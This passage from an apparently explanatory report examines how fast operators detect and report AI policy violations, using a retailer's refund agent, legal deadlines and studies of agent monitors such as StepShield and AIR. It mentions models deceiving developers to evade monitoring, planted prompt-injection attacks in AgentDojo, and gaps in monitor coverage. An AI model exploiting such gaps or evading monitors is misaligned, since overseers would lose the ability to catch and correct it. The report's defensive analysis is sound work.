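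ACFE concludes that active methods can uncover fraud up to four times faster than passive ones, which is the ratio of 24 months to six. But automated monitoring and surveillance together found only about 5% of the frauds, so a company that buys monitoring software because of the seven-month median can't expect it to find most of its frauds in that time.

False refunds and cancelled sales at the till, which somewhat resemble the retailer's problem, also lasted a long time, with a median of 12 months. The median loss was only $1,200 a month, and small, regular losses probably attract little attention. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, compared with eight months for those by ordinary employees, perhaps because senior people can override checks or discourage questions.

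Like dwell times, these durations are a poor benchmark for most AI systems, because in 89% of the ACFE cases the fraudster tried to conceal the fraud, often by forging or altering documents. They are a better benchmark for violations where the agent can edit its own log or an employee uses the agent to commit fraud.

### Reading a split by source of discovery

Each case counts only under the source that found it first, so these figures do not show that internal monitoring detects fraud faster than outsiders do. When the police told a company about a fraud after 24 months, every internal control had missed it for that long. The figure therefore reflects the company's controls more than the speed of the police.

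Each source's latency is informative only alongside the share of violations it found, because a monitor can have a short median latency while missing most violations. Suppose the retailer's monitor examines each refund only once, on the day of payment. Any violation it finds will have a latency of less than a day. If it catches 10% of violations and customers report the other 90% after a median of 40 days, the monitor's median will be excellent but the retailer's overall median will be poor.

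Better monitoring can make customers look slower at reporting violations. Suppose customers report six violations after 2, 4, 6, 20, 30 and 40 days, for a median of 13 days. The retailer then improves its monitor, which catches the first three before any customer reports them. The median for the remaining three is 30 days, although no customer has become slower.

Tips are useful even though they are relatively slow. In the ACFE survey, 55% of tips came from employees and 21% from customers. Frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a formal reporting mechanism and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with such a mechanism may be better run in other ways, so the mechanism probably does not account for the whole difference. Still, it costs an AI operator little to give customers and staff a simple way to report odd decisions, and their reports may reveal violations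 that its monitor was not designed to find.

### Legal reporting deadlines

The table covers the main laws in Europe, California and New York that set deadlines for reporting certain incidents to an authority. It also includes the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

| Text | Trigger | Deadline | Date of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 33 | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours after becoming aware, where feasible | 25 May 2018 |
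| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | 15 days after becoming aware; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Serious incident with a model that poses systemic risk | After becoming aware of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | 2 August 2025 for the underlying legal duty; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
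| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident with a frontier model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety incident with a frontier model | 72 hours after learning of or determining the incident | 1 January 2027 |

The deadlines in Article 73 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems with sensitive uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as machinery. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so its deadlines have little practical effect before those dates.

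The GDPR's 72-hour limit may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending it to 96 hours and requiring notification only when a breach is likely to create a high risk for people. This proposal is separate from the amendments to the AI Act, and the 72-hour limit remains in force unless legislators adopt the proposal.

The legal reporting deadlines apply to a much narrower set of events than violations of a stated policy. Under the AI Act, a serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's law covers frontier models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its critical safety incidents include a loss of control that causes injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring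 in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

None of these deadlines applies to the retailer's unapproved refunds. If the agent had sent one customer's order history to another, that would have been a personal data breach, and Article 33 of the GDPR could have required the retailer to notify the authority unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. Most policy violations, like the refunds, will have no legal reporting deadline, so the operator has to set its own for telling the people affected.

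The GDPR and the AI Act both let an operator meet the deadlines with an incomplete initial report and supply the details later. The code of practice also calls for updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution, but it does not limit how long resolution may take.

### When an operator becomes aware

All these periods start when the company becomes aware of an incident, discovers it or determines that it has occurred. A period may start at the alert, at human confirmation or at some point between them, depending on exactly what these terms mean.

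The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates Europe's privacy regulators, interprets "aware" in the GDPR as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. A company may first investigate briefly whether a breach has occurred, and does not count as aware during that time. If the alert on Wednesday at 14:00 had concerned leaked order histories, the retailer would have been aware by 16:30, when the employee confirmed the leak, and the 72 hours would have ended on Saturday afternoon. Notification latency, measured from the alert, could then have reached 74.5 hours without breaking the rule.

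An unreliable monitor can delay the start of the legal reporting period. The model judge described earlier sends reviewers about 216 flags a day, of which 16 are real, so a single flag has about a 7% chance of being correct. That is far from reasonable certainty. If the flag waits six hours in the queue, the retailer probably is not aware of the breach during those hours. But the Board expects companies to investigate promptly, so a queue of several weeks would be hard to defend.

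Under Article 73, the provider that supplied the system must report the incident, but the reporting period may start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of it. Providers therefore have a reason to make customers tell them about incidents quickly. The AI Act separately requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately.

A company can be found late in reporting a breach even if it reports soon after learning of it. In December 2020 Ireland's data protection authority fined Twitter's Dublin company €450,000 for notifying a breach late and documenting it badly. Twitter's US company, which processed data for the Dublin company, had been examining the problem since late December 2018. The Dublin company's data protection officer learned of it only on 7 January 2019, and the company notified the authority the next day. The authority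 decided that the Dublin company should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, because with an effective process the US company would have told it by then.

New York's wording has varied on when the 72 hours start. Under the bill that the legislature passed in 2025, they started when a developer learned of an incident or had enough facts to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When the governor's office announced the agreed version that December, it said the period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. A developer could have enough facts on Monday but not make its determination until Friday, a gap longer than the deadline itself.

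### The incentive not to look

The time from the first violation until it is reported to an authority is detection latency plus notification latency. Legal reporting deadlines limit only notification latency.

Suppose two companies use similar systems for a purpose that Article 73 covers, and both systems start causing the same kind of serious harm on 1 March. The first company checks its decisions daily, detects the problem on 2 March and has to report it by 17 March. The second has no monitoring and learns of the problem from a lawsuit on 1 December. If it reports by 16 December, it has met the same 15-day limit, after nine more months of harm. The first company will tend to find more incidents and file more reports, so it may look less safe to anyone who compares the number of reports.

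Companies do care about such appearances. Among the organisations in the ACFE survey that did not refer a fraud to law enforcement, 35% gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. This suggests that the consequences of disclosure affect their decisions, but it does not prove that anyone avoids looking, because these organisations had already found the frauds. The incentive to avoid looking is stronger where the harm falls on other people, such as job applicants whom a screening system wrongly rejects, than where violations cost the operator money. The retailer, for example, wants to know about unapproved refunds whether or not it has to report them.

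Legislators have partly addressed this problem by imposing separate duties to monitor. The GDPR requires appropriate security measures, including regular testing of whether they work, and under its preamble companies should be able to establish immediately whether a breach has occurred. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime, and deployers must monitor the systems too. Under the code of practice, companies should look for incidents in outside sources, such as media reports and research papers, and make it easy for users to report them.

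California relies more on disclosure and employees. Large frontier developers must publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and give staff an anonymous internal channel for reporting serious dangers. Employee tips revealed almost a quarter of the frauds in the ACFE survey, so such a channel could shorten detection latency if staff can see the problem.

These duties make deliberate ignorance risky, since a company that meets its reporting deadline can still face a penalty for inadequate monitoring. But they don't limit how long detection can take, and an authority might not examine a company's monitoring until an incident has come to light. Logs may also be gone by then, because the AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. If a violation lasted 12 months, like the median fraud, a company that kept logs only that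 long would have none from the first half.

A fixed limit on detection latency would be difficult to apply, because some violations are much harder to find than others. Authorities could more easily require every report to state when the incident began, when the first alert or complaint arrived, and when an employee confirmed the incident. California's reports already include the date of the incident, and the code of practice asks for start and end dates, or the best approximations. With the date of the first alert as well, an authority could calculate detection latency for each reported incident and ask companies to explain long delays.

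## Experiments with planted violations

Operators usually have to reconstruct an incident's start date from logs, which may be incomplete. An operator that plants violations itself knows when each one began and can include the ones nobody finds in its measurements. Planting violations is therefore the most direct way to measure detection latency, although the result covers only the kinds of violation the operator thought to plant.

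### Designing the test

To test how quickly its staff and monitors find unapproved refunds, the retailer could have an employee pay one through the agent's account, leaving the same entries in the log as the faulty update did. Asking the agent for $260 under a false name is not enough, because an agent that works properly will seek approval and commit no violation.

The refunds should go to accounts that the retailer controls, so that no customer gains or loses anything. Those accounts also need an ordinary purchase history. If the retailer had opened all of them that week, a fraud filter might stop the refunds for that reason, and the test would not show whether missing approvals are detected.

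The mix of easy and hard cases can greatly change the result. Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues (2026) tested monitors for coding agents in *StepShield*. In the first version of the paper, they sorted violations into obvious, clear and subtle ones. A language model judge flagged 78% of the obvious violations in time, 61% of the clear ones and 38% of the subtle ones. Its overall score is 59% with equal numbers of each, but would have been 72% with 80% obvious, 10% clear and 10% subtle violations. These levels describe how hard a violation is to detect, not how much harm it does. The retailer should vary both, since a $2,000 refund may be no easier to find than a $205 one, and report each level separately.

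Random timing matters because many checks run on a schedule. Approvals reach the retailer's central log at 02:00 every night. A refund planted at 01:30 waits half an hour before anyone can check it against the log, and one planted at 02:30 waits almost a day. If the employee always planted refunds at 01:30, the test would understate the average wait by 11.5 hours.

Reviewers can know that the retailer runs such tests, but not when it runs them or which cases it has planted, because then they will look harder than usual. One person outside the team should keep a sealed list of the planted cases and their times. Staff should treat every alert as real until that person tells them otherwise, because a reviewer who thinks an odd refund is probably a test may ignore a real violation.

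The keeper of the list also has to limit the side effects. When the retailer suspended the agent's authority to pay refunds, customers with valid $40 claims had to wait too. In a test, the keeper can record when somebody orders the suspension and then cancel it before it takes effect. Afterwards the retailer removes the planted refunds from its accounts and from its statistics on real violations.

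The retailer should fix the end date in advance, for example 60 days after the last planting. Otherwise, a manager might stop the test just after a run of quick detections. Violations still undetected on that date count as censored observations in the survival estimate described earlier.

A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Even if staff find all 20 planted violations, they could still miss up to 14% in the long run, at 95% confidence. The planted violations also have to be independent. If ten planted refunds all cite the same non-existent supervisor, a reviewer who finds one will quickly find the other nine, so the retailer learns little more than it would from one.

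The retailer can plant a recurring fault as well as single violations. It could switch off the approval step for a group of test accounts and let the agent pay refunds to them for two weeks. Staff who find the fault then work out when it began, and the retailer compares their answer with the true start time. The comparison indicates how accurate staff are likely to be when they date real faults, which the retailer cannot otherwise verify.

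### Recorded runs and live operations

Researchers usually test monitors on recorded runs, or trajectories, which list everything an agent did on one task, step by step. Replaying these runs harms nobody, and it lets researchers test several monitors on the same violations across thousands of runs. But a replay ends with the monitor's flag, so researchers cannot use it to measure how long a flag goes unread or how long the reader then takes to act.

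A test in a live operation covers the whole chain, including night shifts, backlogs and staff holidays. It produces far fewer cases, because each one takes staff time, and staff who have seen several planted refunds may learn to recognise them. Test systems in which real agents run and automatic controls respond, but no employees take part, fall between recorded runs and live tests. The retailer could use recorded runs to choose a monitor and a live test to find out how well that monitor works in its own organisation.

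### Timing the first flag

Most tests of agent monitors record only whether the monitor classified a finished run correctly. StepShield also records the step at which the monitor first raised a flag. The paper first appeared in January 2026, and its revised version contains 9,429 runs, all generated by language models. To produce a violating run, the researchers gave a model a task, a type of violation and the step at which to depart from the task. Runs had 3 to 20 steps, and the researchers chose the violating step at random from all but the first and last. The types of violation came mainly from incidents that team members say they saw in companies' systems.

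Even when a violation is planted, its onset is not perfectly certain, because a model may depart from its task a step earlier or later than instructed. A second model checked every run, and four of the paper's authors reviewed the doubtful ones and a sample of the rest. Their agreement on where the violation began was high but not complete, with a kappa of 0.82. But the onset of a planted refund is certain, because it is the time of payment.

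The main test used 108 violating and 108 clean runs, based on incident templates that the researchers had not used to develop the monitors. Each monitor saw one proposed step at a time, before the agent would have carried it out. The first monitor, the judge, was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. The second searched each step for 847 text patterns from public security catalogues. The third enforced 23 kinds of constraint, such as a ban on writing files outside a set directory. The fourth checked the patterns first and sent uncertain steps to the judge.

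| Monitor | Violating runs flagged | Share of these flagged within three steps of onset | Share of all violating runs flagged in that window | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 95.4% | 89% | 85% | 5.6% |
| 847 patterns | 86.1% | 23% | 20% | 77.8% |
| 23 constraints | 24.1% | 8% | 2% | 25.0% |
| Patterns, then judge | 75.9% | 40% | 30% | 44.4% |

Felicia and colleagues emphasise the second column of figures, which covers only the runs a monitor flagged. A monitor could score 100% there by catching one violation at the right step and missing the other 107. The third column, the product of the first two, is more useful to an operator. By that measure, the judge caught about 85% of violations early and the patterns about 20%.

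The three-step window is generous for such short runs. Given how the researchers drew the run lengths and violating steps, about 44% of violating runs end within three steps of onset, and in those runs any flag from onset onwards counts as early, even one on the final step. However, the judge's median delay was zero steps, so it usually flagged the violating step.

### Flags that come before the violation

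On average, the patterns raised their first flag five steps before onset, compared with 0.4 steps for the judge. This gap overstates the patterns' speed, because their early flags came from matching harmless code before the agent had done anything wrong. The patterns also flagged 77.8% of clean runs for similar reasons. Stopping the agent at every such flag would prevent some violations but would also halt most of its legitimate work.

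In StepShield, the steps before onset contain no fault, so a premature flag is a false alarm that happens to precede a violation. Such a flag also differs from catching the retailer's faulty update before the first bad refund, because in that case the fault already existed.

The first version of the paper counted these violations as caught early if the flag came at or before onset, so a monitor that flagged the first step of every run would have received a perfect score. Felicia and colleagues reported 59% for the judge and 26% for the patterns by that measure. The revised measure removes this loophole by starting the window at onset.

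The scoring counts only the first flag in a run, which still penalizes monitors that flag often. In a live operation, a reviewer might dismiss a false flag at step 3 and leave the monitor running, and it might then correctly flag a violation at step 8. The 20% figure for the patterns therefore excludes any violation they would have flagged on time after a false flag. However, this monitor is wrong so often that a reviewer might no longer be paying attention by step 8.

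### False alarms when violations are rare

Half of the runs in the main test contain a violation, far more than an operator would expect to see. Felicia and colleagues therefore also calculate what share of the judge's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of runs violated the policy, and get 60%. They call the 8.1% rate realistic, but it comes from the composition of their own dataset, not from a deployed system.

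If instead one run in 1,000 contains a violation, then 100 out of 100,000 runs violate the policy, and the judge flags about 95 of them. It also flags 5.6% of the 99,900 clean runs, or about 5,600. Only 1.7% of its alerts are correct, so a reviewer would check about 60 alerts for each real violation found. For the patterns, the share of correct alerts falls to about 0.1%.

A judge that flags less readily may serve such an operator better. OpenAI's o4-mini caught 88% of violating runs in the same test and wrongly flagged only 0.9% of clean ones. At one violation in 1,000 runs, about 9% of its alerts would be correct, five times the share for GPT-4.1-mini. It also caught about as many violations early (85% of the total), because a larger share of its flags fell within the window. However, the 0.9% represents one false alarm in 108 clean runs, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as about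 5%. An operator that expects rare violations needs to test a monitor on thousands of clean runs from its own system before it can predict the workload.

### Are pattern-based monitors too slow?

Felicia and colleagues conclude that rule-based detectors fail on timing. They found that the detectors' flags were no better placed than flags at random steps, which would fall within the window 24% of the time. They attribute this to the method itself, because the detectors' patterns match the form of the code rather than its purpose.

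Two rule-based monitors and 216 generated runs by coding agents are limited evidence for such a broad claim. The monitors' patterns came from general security catalogues, and nobody had adapted them to a particular agent's work. Code that deletes a file may be a violation in one task and the purpose of another, and a fixed pattern cannot distinguish the two unless somebody has narrowed it to the violation.

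False-alarm rates in the paper depend heavily on the choice of cases. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, reported in the appendix, the patterns wrongly flagged 18.6% of clean runs and the judge 36.4%, whereas in the main test the patterns had the higher rate. Felicia and colleagues explain that the clean runs in the larger set came from the same templates they had used to develop the patterns, which made those runs unusually easy for the patterns and unusually hard for the judge. This is a good reason to prefer the held-out test for comparing the two methods. But it also suggests that patterns produce far fewer false alarms when the people writing them know the kind of work the agent does, as an operator normally would.

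The judge still led on early detection in the larger set, 59% to 26%, which supports the claim about timing. But these figures are hard to interpret because they match those in the first version of the paper, which defined early detection differently.

Other rule-based monitors are designed around the work of a single agent. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records an agent's normal runs during a trial period and derives rules from them about which tools the agent may use, in what order and with what inputs. The system assumes that the agent does not misbehave during the trial. The retailer's test for unapproved refunds is simpler. It compares a few fields in the log, and when those fields are complete, it can identify the first bad refund exactly. StepShield's results are a reason not to use a general list of patterns to monitor an agent that writes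 code, but they provide little evidence about a rule like the retailer's.

### Checking and responding while the agent runs

A recorded run cannot show how long it takes to stop an agent and undo its actions. In *AIR*, Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026) measured this with agents that wrote code, controlled a simulated household robot or used a web browser. Their system, also called AIR, compares each finished action with rules in plain language, such as one against copying a sensitive file into an unprotected folder. If the agent's own language model, GPT-5, flags an incident, it follows the rule's instructions for containing and reversing the incident, then writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

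The researchers gave the agents risky tasks from existing test collections, rather than inserting violations directly, and judged by hand whether an incident resulted. Many tasks produced none because the agent refused or was not capable enough. The browser agent caused incidents in only 47 of 210 tasks. AIR detected 729 of the 757 incidents across all three agents, or 96%.

| Agent | Agent's execution time | Check | Response | Writing a new rule |
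|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 10.2 s | 6.9 s | 10.5 s | 49.3 s |
| Household robot | 20.8 s | 8.6 s | 22.2 s | 94.0 s |
| Browser | 74.3 s | 11.7 s | 25.9 s | 36.3 s |

Of these, the check is the closest to detection latency. The response covers containment and some of the redress, and the new rule is a kind of repair. Doing all of this in one to two minutes is impressive, but AIR starts its check only after an action is complete, when the harm may already be permanent. In 18 of the 25 categories of risky coding task, the researchers considered recovery impossible or not applicable, for example because the agent had already posted a sensitive file online. For such violations, a check before the action is more useful than a fast response afterwards.

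The detection rate probably overstates how well AIR works, because Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk categories in the test collections. When GPT-5 wrote the rules instead, with examples to follow, detection fell from 96% to 85% for the code agent, from 94% to 89% for the browser agent and from 100% to 96% for the household robot. AIR raised no false alarms on 85 safe tasks, but the browser agent failed to complete 27 of its 35 safe tasks, which left less normal activity that could have triggered one. AIR's checks also made safe tasks take about 40% longer.

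Rules that a program can evaluate work much faster. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Pathak and Jain, 2026) describes a prototype that applies such rules to telemetry, the data that software sends out about what it is doing. Five agents processed shop orders containing personal data from customers in the European Union. The researchers planted 25 violations in each of ten runs of 500 operations, including transfers of data to the wrong region and processing without consent. Each operation's telemetry recorded what kind of data it involved, where the data came from and which agents had handled it, and 25 rules checked these fields.

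The median time from the end of a logged operation was 8.4 milliseconds to a violation signal and 127 milliseconds to an enforcement action. The 99th-percentile times were 23 and 192 milliseconds. The prototype blocked 98.3% of the 250 planted violations and wrongly acted on 0.9% of legitimate operations. Its rules are as mechanical as StepShield's patterns, but they check fields designed for the purpose instead of searching through code, which probably explains much of the difference in false alarms.

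For comparison, Pathak and Jain connected ordinary monitoring software to a dashboard with no automatic enforcement. This setup took 15.2 seconds to detect a violation and prevented 27.1% of violations. Another product checked each agent separately and prevented 78.8%. It could miss a case in which one agent passed European data to a second, which then forwarded it to a third in the United States, because neither transfer looked wrong on its own. Pathak and Jain used the other products' default settings and did not give them the data's history, so the comparison mainly shows how useful that history is.

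The test also shows why it helps to know how many violations there were. Pathak and Jain report a higher success rate, 99.7%, for 12,000 recorded operations in which they had planted nothing. About 37 violations escaped, which is 0.3% of all the records, but many of those records presumably contained no violation. If only 600 contained one, the prototype missed about 6% of violations. The planted test avoids this problem because the researchers knew there were 250 violations. But they planted only four known kinds, at a fixed rate of 5%, and they acknowledge that the prototype might do worse against other kinds.

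### Better records without a better monitor

An operator can also detect more violations by changing what the agent records. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) tested this as part of a proposal for compensating users. Under the proposal, the agent's provider deposits money and promises the agent will follow certain rules. A user who believes the agent broke a rule files a claim, and a program checks the recorded run and pays out if the claim is right.

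The researchers ran the program on three existing collections of test tasks. In one, AgentDojo, the material an agent reads contains instructions planted by an attacker, and a successful attack counts as a violation. In the other two, customer-service and office agents broke their rules without any attack. Using the agents' ordinary records, the program identified 63.6% of the 709 runs with violations. This rose to 79.8% after the researchers changed the software around the agents to record more facts in fixed fields. The share of clean runs with a false alarm rose only slightly, from 6.7% to 7.4%.

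| Test collection | Runs with violations | Found with original records | Found with added records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted attacks) | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not changed |
| Customer service | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) |
| Office work | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) |

The whole improvement came from customer service, where detection more than tripled. The overall figure rose by much less because AgentDojo supplied 60% of the violations and the researchers left its records unchanged. The customer-service agents have to get a customer's consent before they change a booking or an order, but the original record contained that consent only as part of a conversation. This is the same kind of gap as the missing approval field that makes some of the retailer's refunds undecidable. In the revised setup, the agent asks for approval through a separate tool, which records the exact action the customer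 approved. The researchers also added rules that used the new fields, so the gain comes from the records and the rules together.

Many of the violations the program still missed involve what the agent told the customer. In 81 runs, the program would have had to determine whether a statement came from the customer or the agent's tools, or whether the agent made it up. It can't determine this from any approval field, so an operator would need a person or a model judge to read the conversation.

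When violations aren't planted, somebody also has to decide which runs contain them. For customer service and office work, Hua and colleagues used the majority verdict of three language models and had two people check 30 runs from each. The models agreed with the people on 27 of the customer service runs and 24 of the office runs, but they found only one of the five violations that the people found in the office runs. The true number of violations in the office tasks is therefore probably well above eight, and the program's detection rate there is uncertain.

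The study did not measure detection latency. The program needs about 0.3 seconds to check a record of 10,000 entries, but it starts only after a user notices something and files a claim. The company then has up to three days to supply the evidence. The time a user takes to suspect a violation will usually matter to them far more than the speed of the check.

### Milliseconds in the agent, days in the organisation

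The retailer took more than two days to detect its unapproved refunds. The results so far range from milliseconds to seconds, but these studies measured a much shorter part of the process.

| Case | Timing starts | Timing stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felicia and colleagues, model judge | First violating step | First flag | Median of 0 steps |
| Xiao and colleagues | A finished action triggers a rule | AIR decides that an incident occurred | 7 to 12 seconds |
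| Pathak and Jain | A logged operation ends | Violation signal | Median of 8.4 milliseconds |
| The retailer | First unapproved refund | Monitor's alert | 2 days, 4 hours and 20 minutes |

In the two studies that used clock time, a working monitor received the relevant facts immediately and already had a rule for identifying the violation. Most of the retailer's delay occurred because these conditions were missing. Approvals reached the log only in the nightly batch, so even an instant check could not have found the refund before then, and no monitor examined them for another 36 hours. Xiao and colleagues similarly warn against comparing their times with the dwell times that security firms report.

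A prevented violation has no detection latency if the operator treats the check as part of the system, as the retailer may with its approval step. Latency then depends on the violations that get past the check, which a figure in milliseconds does not include. Suppose a monitor catches 98.3% of violations almost instantly, and customers report the other 1.7% after 40 days on average. The mean latency is 0.017 × 40 = 0.68 days, or about 16 hours. If the monitor took 15 seconds instead of 8.4 milliseconds, the mean would rise by about 15 seconds. If it caught 99.3% of violations, the mean would fall by almost ten hours.

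None of these studies measured how long an organisation's own staff take to notice a violation that the monitor has missed. The retailer could measure this by planting some of its refunds outside the monitor's coverage, for example in a shop whose records are not sent to it. Only a customer complaint, an audit or an attentive employee could then reveal them. Since the refunds go to accounts that the retailer controls, it would have to write some of the complaints itself, and could also measure how long a complaint takes to reach someone who recognises the violation.

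## Records from live systems and surveys of operators

Records from live systems cover real violations, unlike tests with planted ones, but they often lack a reliable start time and never include violations that nobody found. The largest public collection of these records comes from social media, where platforms use software and human moderators to enforce published rules.

### The dates in the EU's moderation database

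Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes or restricts a user's content must give the user a statement of reasons covering the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground and the options for redress. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls this statement the most developed existing example of a record with required contents for individual decisions. Platforms also send each statement, without personal data, to a public Transparency Database that the European Commission opened in September 2023.

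Each record shows when the user created the content, when the platform restricted it and when the statement reached the database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) calls the time from creation to restriction the application delay, and the time from restriction to the statement reaching the database the communication delay. *Automated Transparency* (2024) calls the same intervals moderation delay and upload delay. If a user posts a banned video on 3 March, and the platform removes it on 20 March and files the statement on 22 March, the application delay is 17 days and the communication delay is two days.

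The record has no detection date. If another user reported the video on 4 March, detection took one day and removal another 16. If the report came on 19 March, detection took 16 days and removal one. Both cases produce the same record, so the application delay combines detection latency with the time to containment.

The violations in these records are by users, not the AI system. But if the platform's policy is to screen every post when it goes up, a banned post that stays online is also an error by the screening system, and the delay shows how long that error lasted. The opposite error, in which software removes a permitted post, is harder to see because the removal enters the database as an ordinary restriction.

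### Delays by platform and by use of automation

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days.

| Platform | Most common use of automation | Application delay |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | Automated detection and decision (92%) | 89% on the same day |
| LinkedIn | Automated detection, human decision (64%) | 90% within 7 days |
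| Instagram | Automated detection, partly automated decision (93%) | 82% within 7 days |
| Snapchat | None (74%) | 81% within 7 days |
| Facebook | Automated detection, partly automated decision (99%) | 72% within 7 days |
| YouTube | Automated detection, human decision (51%) | 71% after more than 30 days |
| Pinterest | Human detection, partly automated decision (98%) | 71% after more than 30 days |
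| X | None (100%) | 100% on the same day |

The eight platforms' averages cannot isolate the effect of automation, because the platforms also differ in what users post and which rules they enforce most. The averages for TikTok and Pinterest suggest that automated detection is faster, and *Automated Transparency* also links Pinterest's delays to manual detection. But YouTube detected about 79% of its cases automatically and was about as slow as Pinterest, while Snapchat mostly used people and was fairly quick.

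A comparison within one platform and one type of content would be more informative, and it is possible because each record has fields for both automation and dates. It would still favour software, because programs often check a post as it goes up, so they either find a violation at once or miss it, and a user has to report it later. The retailer's monitor had the same advantage because it examined each refund only on the day of payment.

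Delays vary greatly with the type of violation. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Audit of takedown delays across social media*, examined 2024 records in which platforms had labelled the content illegal. They fitted a curve that assumes a constant chance of removal each day, and estimated a mean delay of 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. They call these estimates optimistic because more posts stayed up for very long periods than the curve predicts.

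About 92% of the YouTube records concerned copyright, with an estimated delay of 276 days. The estimated delays for hate speech were similar, at 12 days on YouTube and 10 on TikTok, but for child endangerment they were 88 days on YouTube and one day on TikTok. A single average per platform therefore depends as much on the mix of cases as on the platform's speed.

Most of the long delays probably occur before anyone at the platform knows about the content. Truong and colleagues note that most platforms reported a median of under 24 hours from notice to action in 2024. Those medians also cover content that is not illegal and exclude content that nobody reported, so subtracting them from the delays above would not give a reliable estimate of detection time. The researchers recommend adding the date of detection or notice to each record, which would separate the time before the platform knew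 about the content from the time it then took to act.

### Faults in the records

When a platform restricts an account, it may record the date the user registered as the creation date. If someone registers in 2015, posts spam in 2025 and loses the account the next day, the record can show a delay of ten years for a violation that lasted one day. More than half of Facebook's and Instagram's early records concerned accounts, so their longest delays may partly reflect the age of the accounts.

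Some dates are plainly wrong or hard to believe. Truong and colleagues discarded 2,949 TikTok records with a creation date of 1 January 2000. X claimed that it acted on every early case on the day of posting and without automation, which Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci consider very implausible. In its transparency report for an overlapping period, X described automated enforcement and reported about four times as many actions.

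In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) studied 1.58 billion records from the months around the 2024 European elections and found that concerns about transparency from the launch period persisted. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked 630 million records from the second half of 2025, after the Commission had standardised the platforms' separate transparency reports. X still reported nearly all its decisions as same-day, and Pinterest's median application delay was 372 days.

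Late submissions also leave the data on recent decisions incomplete. In the second half of 2025, the median communication delay was 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 for X. A researcher who downloaded the database on the last day of a month would probably miss more than half of TikTok's decisions from the previous two weeks. Waiting a few months before analysing a period avoids most of this loss.

The records may also cover only a small part of a platform's decisions. YouTube's transparency report lists 29.95 million actions it took on its own initiative against user content for breaking its terms, while the database held 0.17 million. For LinkedIn, the figures were 4.01 million and 0.15 million. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci cannot tell which source is right, and the platforms may count actions differently. But if YouTube's report is right, the database has delays for fewer than 1% of those actions.

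The automation fields are also doubtful, because Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation in their transparency reports but marked no decision in the database as fully automated. Readers usually cannot identify the rule that a post broke, either. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) cites a count in which over 99.8% of statements relied on the platform's own terms, and says most give no further explanation. If a platform bans a kind of post in June and removes examples posted in January, the record shows a delay of at least four months, although the posts broke no rule until June.

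Posts that no one ever restricts are missing from these records. The new transparency reports give some idea of how many there could be, because platforms must state the recall of their automated systems, which is the share of violations they catch. Facebook reported 52%, Instagram 73% and TikTok 94%. YouTube reported 0.15% for user content and 99.96% for advertisements, a gap so large that the two figures may not measure the same thing.

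YouTube reported 98.9% accuracy for user content, but accuracy counts every harmless item that the system leaves alone as correct. If 1% of posts break the rules, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate. An operator that publishes accuracy without recall therefore gives almost no information about how many violations go undetected.

### Prevalence and violative view rate

Platforms also measure how often people see content that breaks the rules. YouTube's violative view rate is the percentage of views that are of violating videos. Facebook's owner, Meta, uses the term prevalence for a similar percentage. To estimate it, a platform draws a random sample of views and has reviewers check what users saw. If 15 of 10,000 sampled views showed violating content, the estimate is 0.15%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08% to 0.25%.

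If one banned video stays up for 300 days and gets 40 views, and another stays up for six hours and gets 50,000, the average time to removal is about 150 days, almost entirely because of the first video. The second accounts for 99.9% of the views. A platform that wants to reduce harm has good reason to concentrate on the second video, even though removing it an hour sooner would barely change the average.

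The view rate also includes violations that the platform's own systems missed, provided the reviewers recognise them in the sample, whereas time to removal covers only content that somebody found. When a platform searches its archive and removes forgotten videos, time to removal rises, as the retailer's average did after a look-back review. The view rate hardly changes, because few people were watching those videos.

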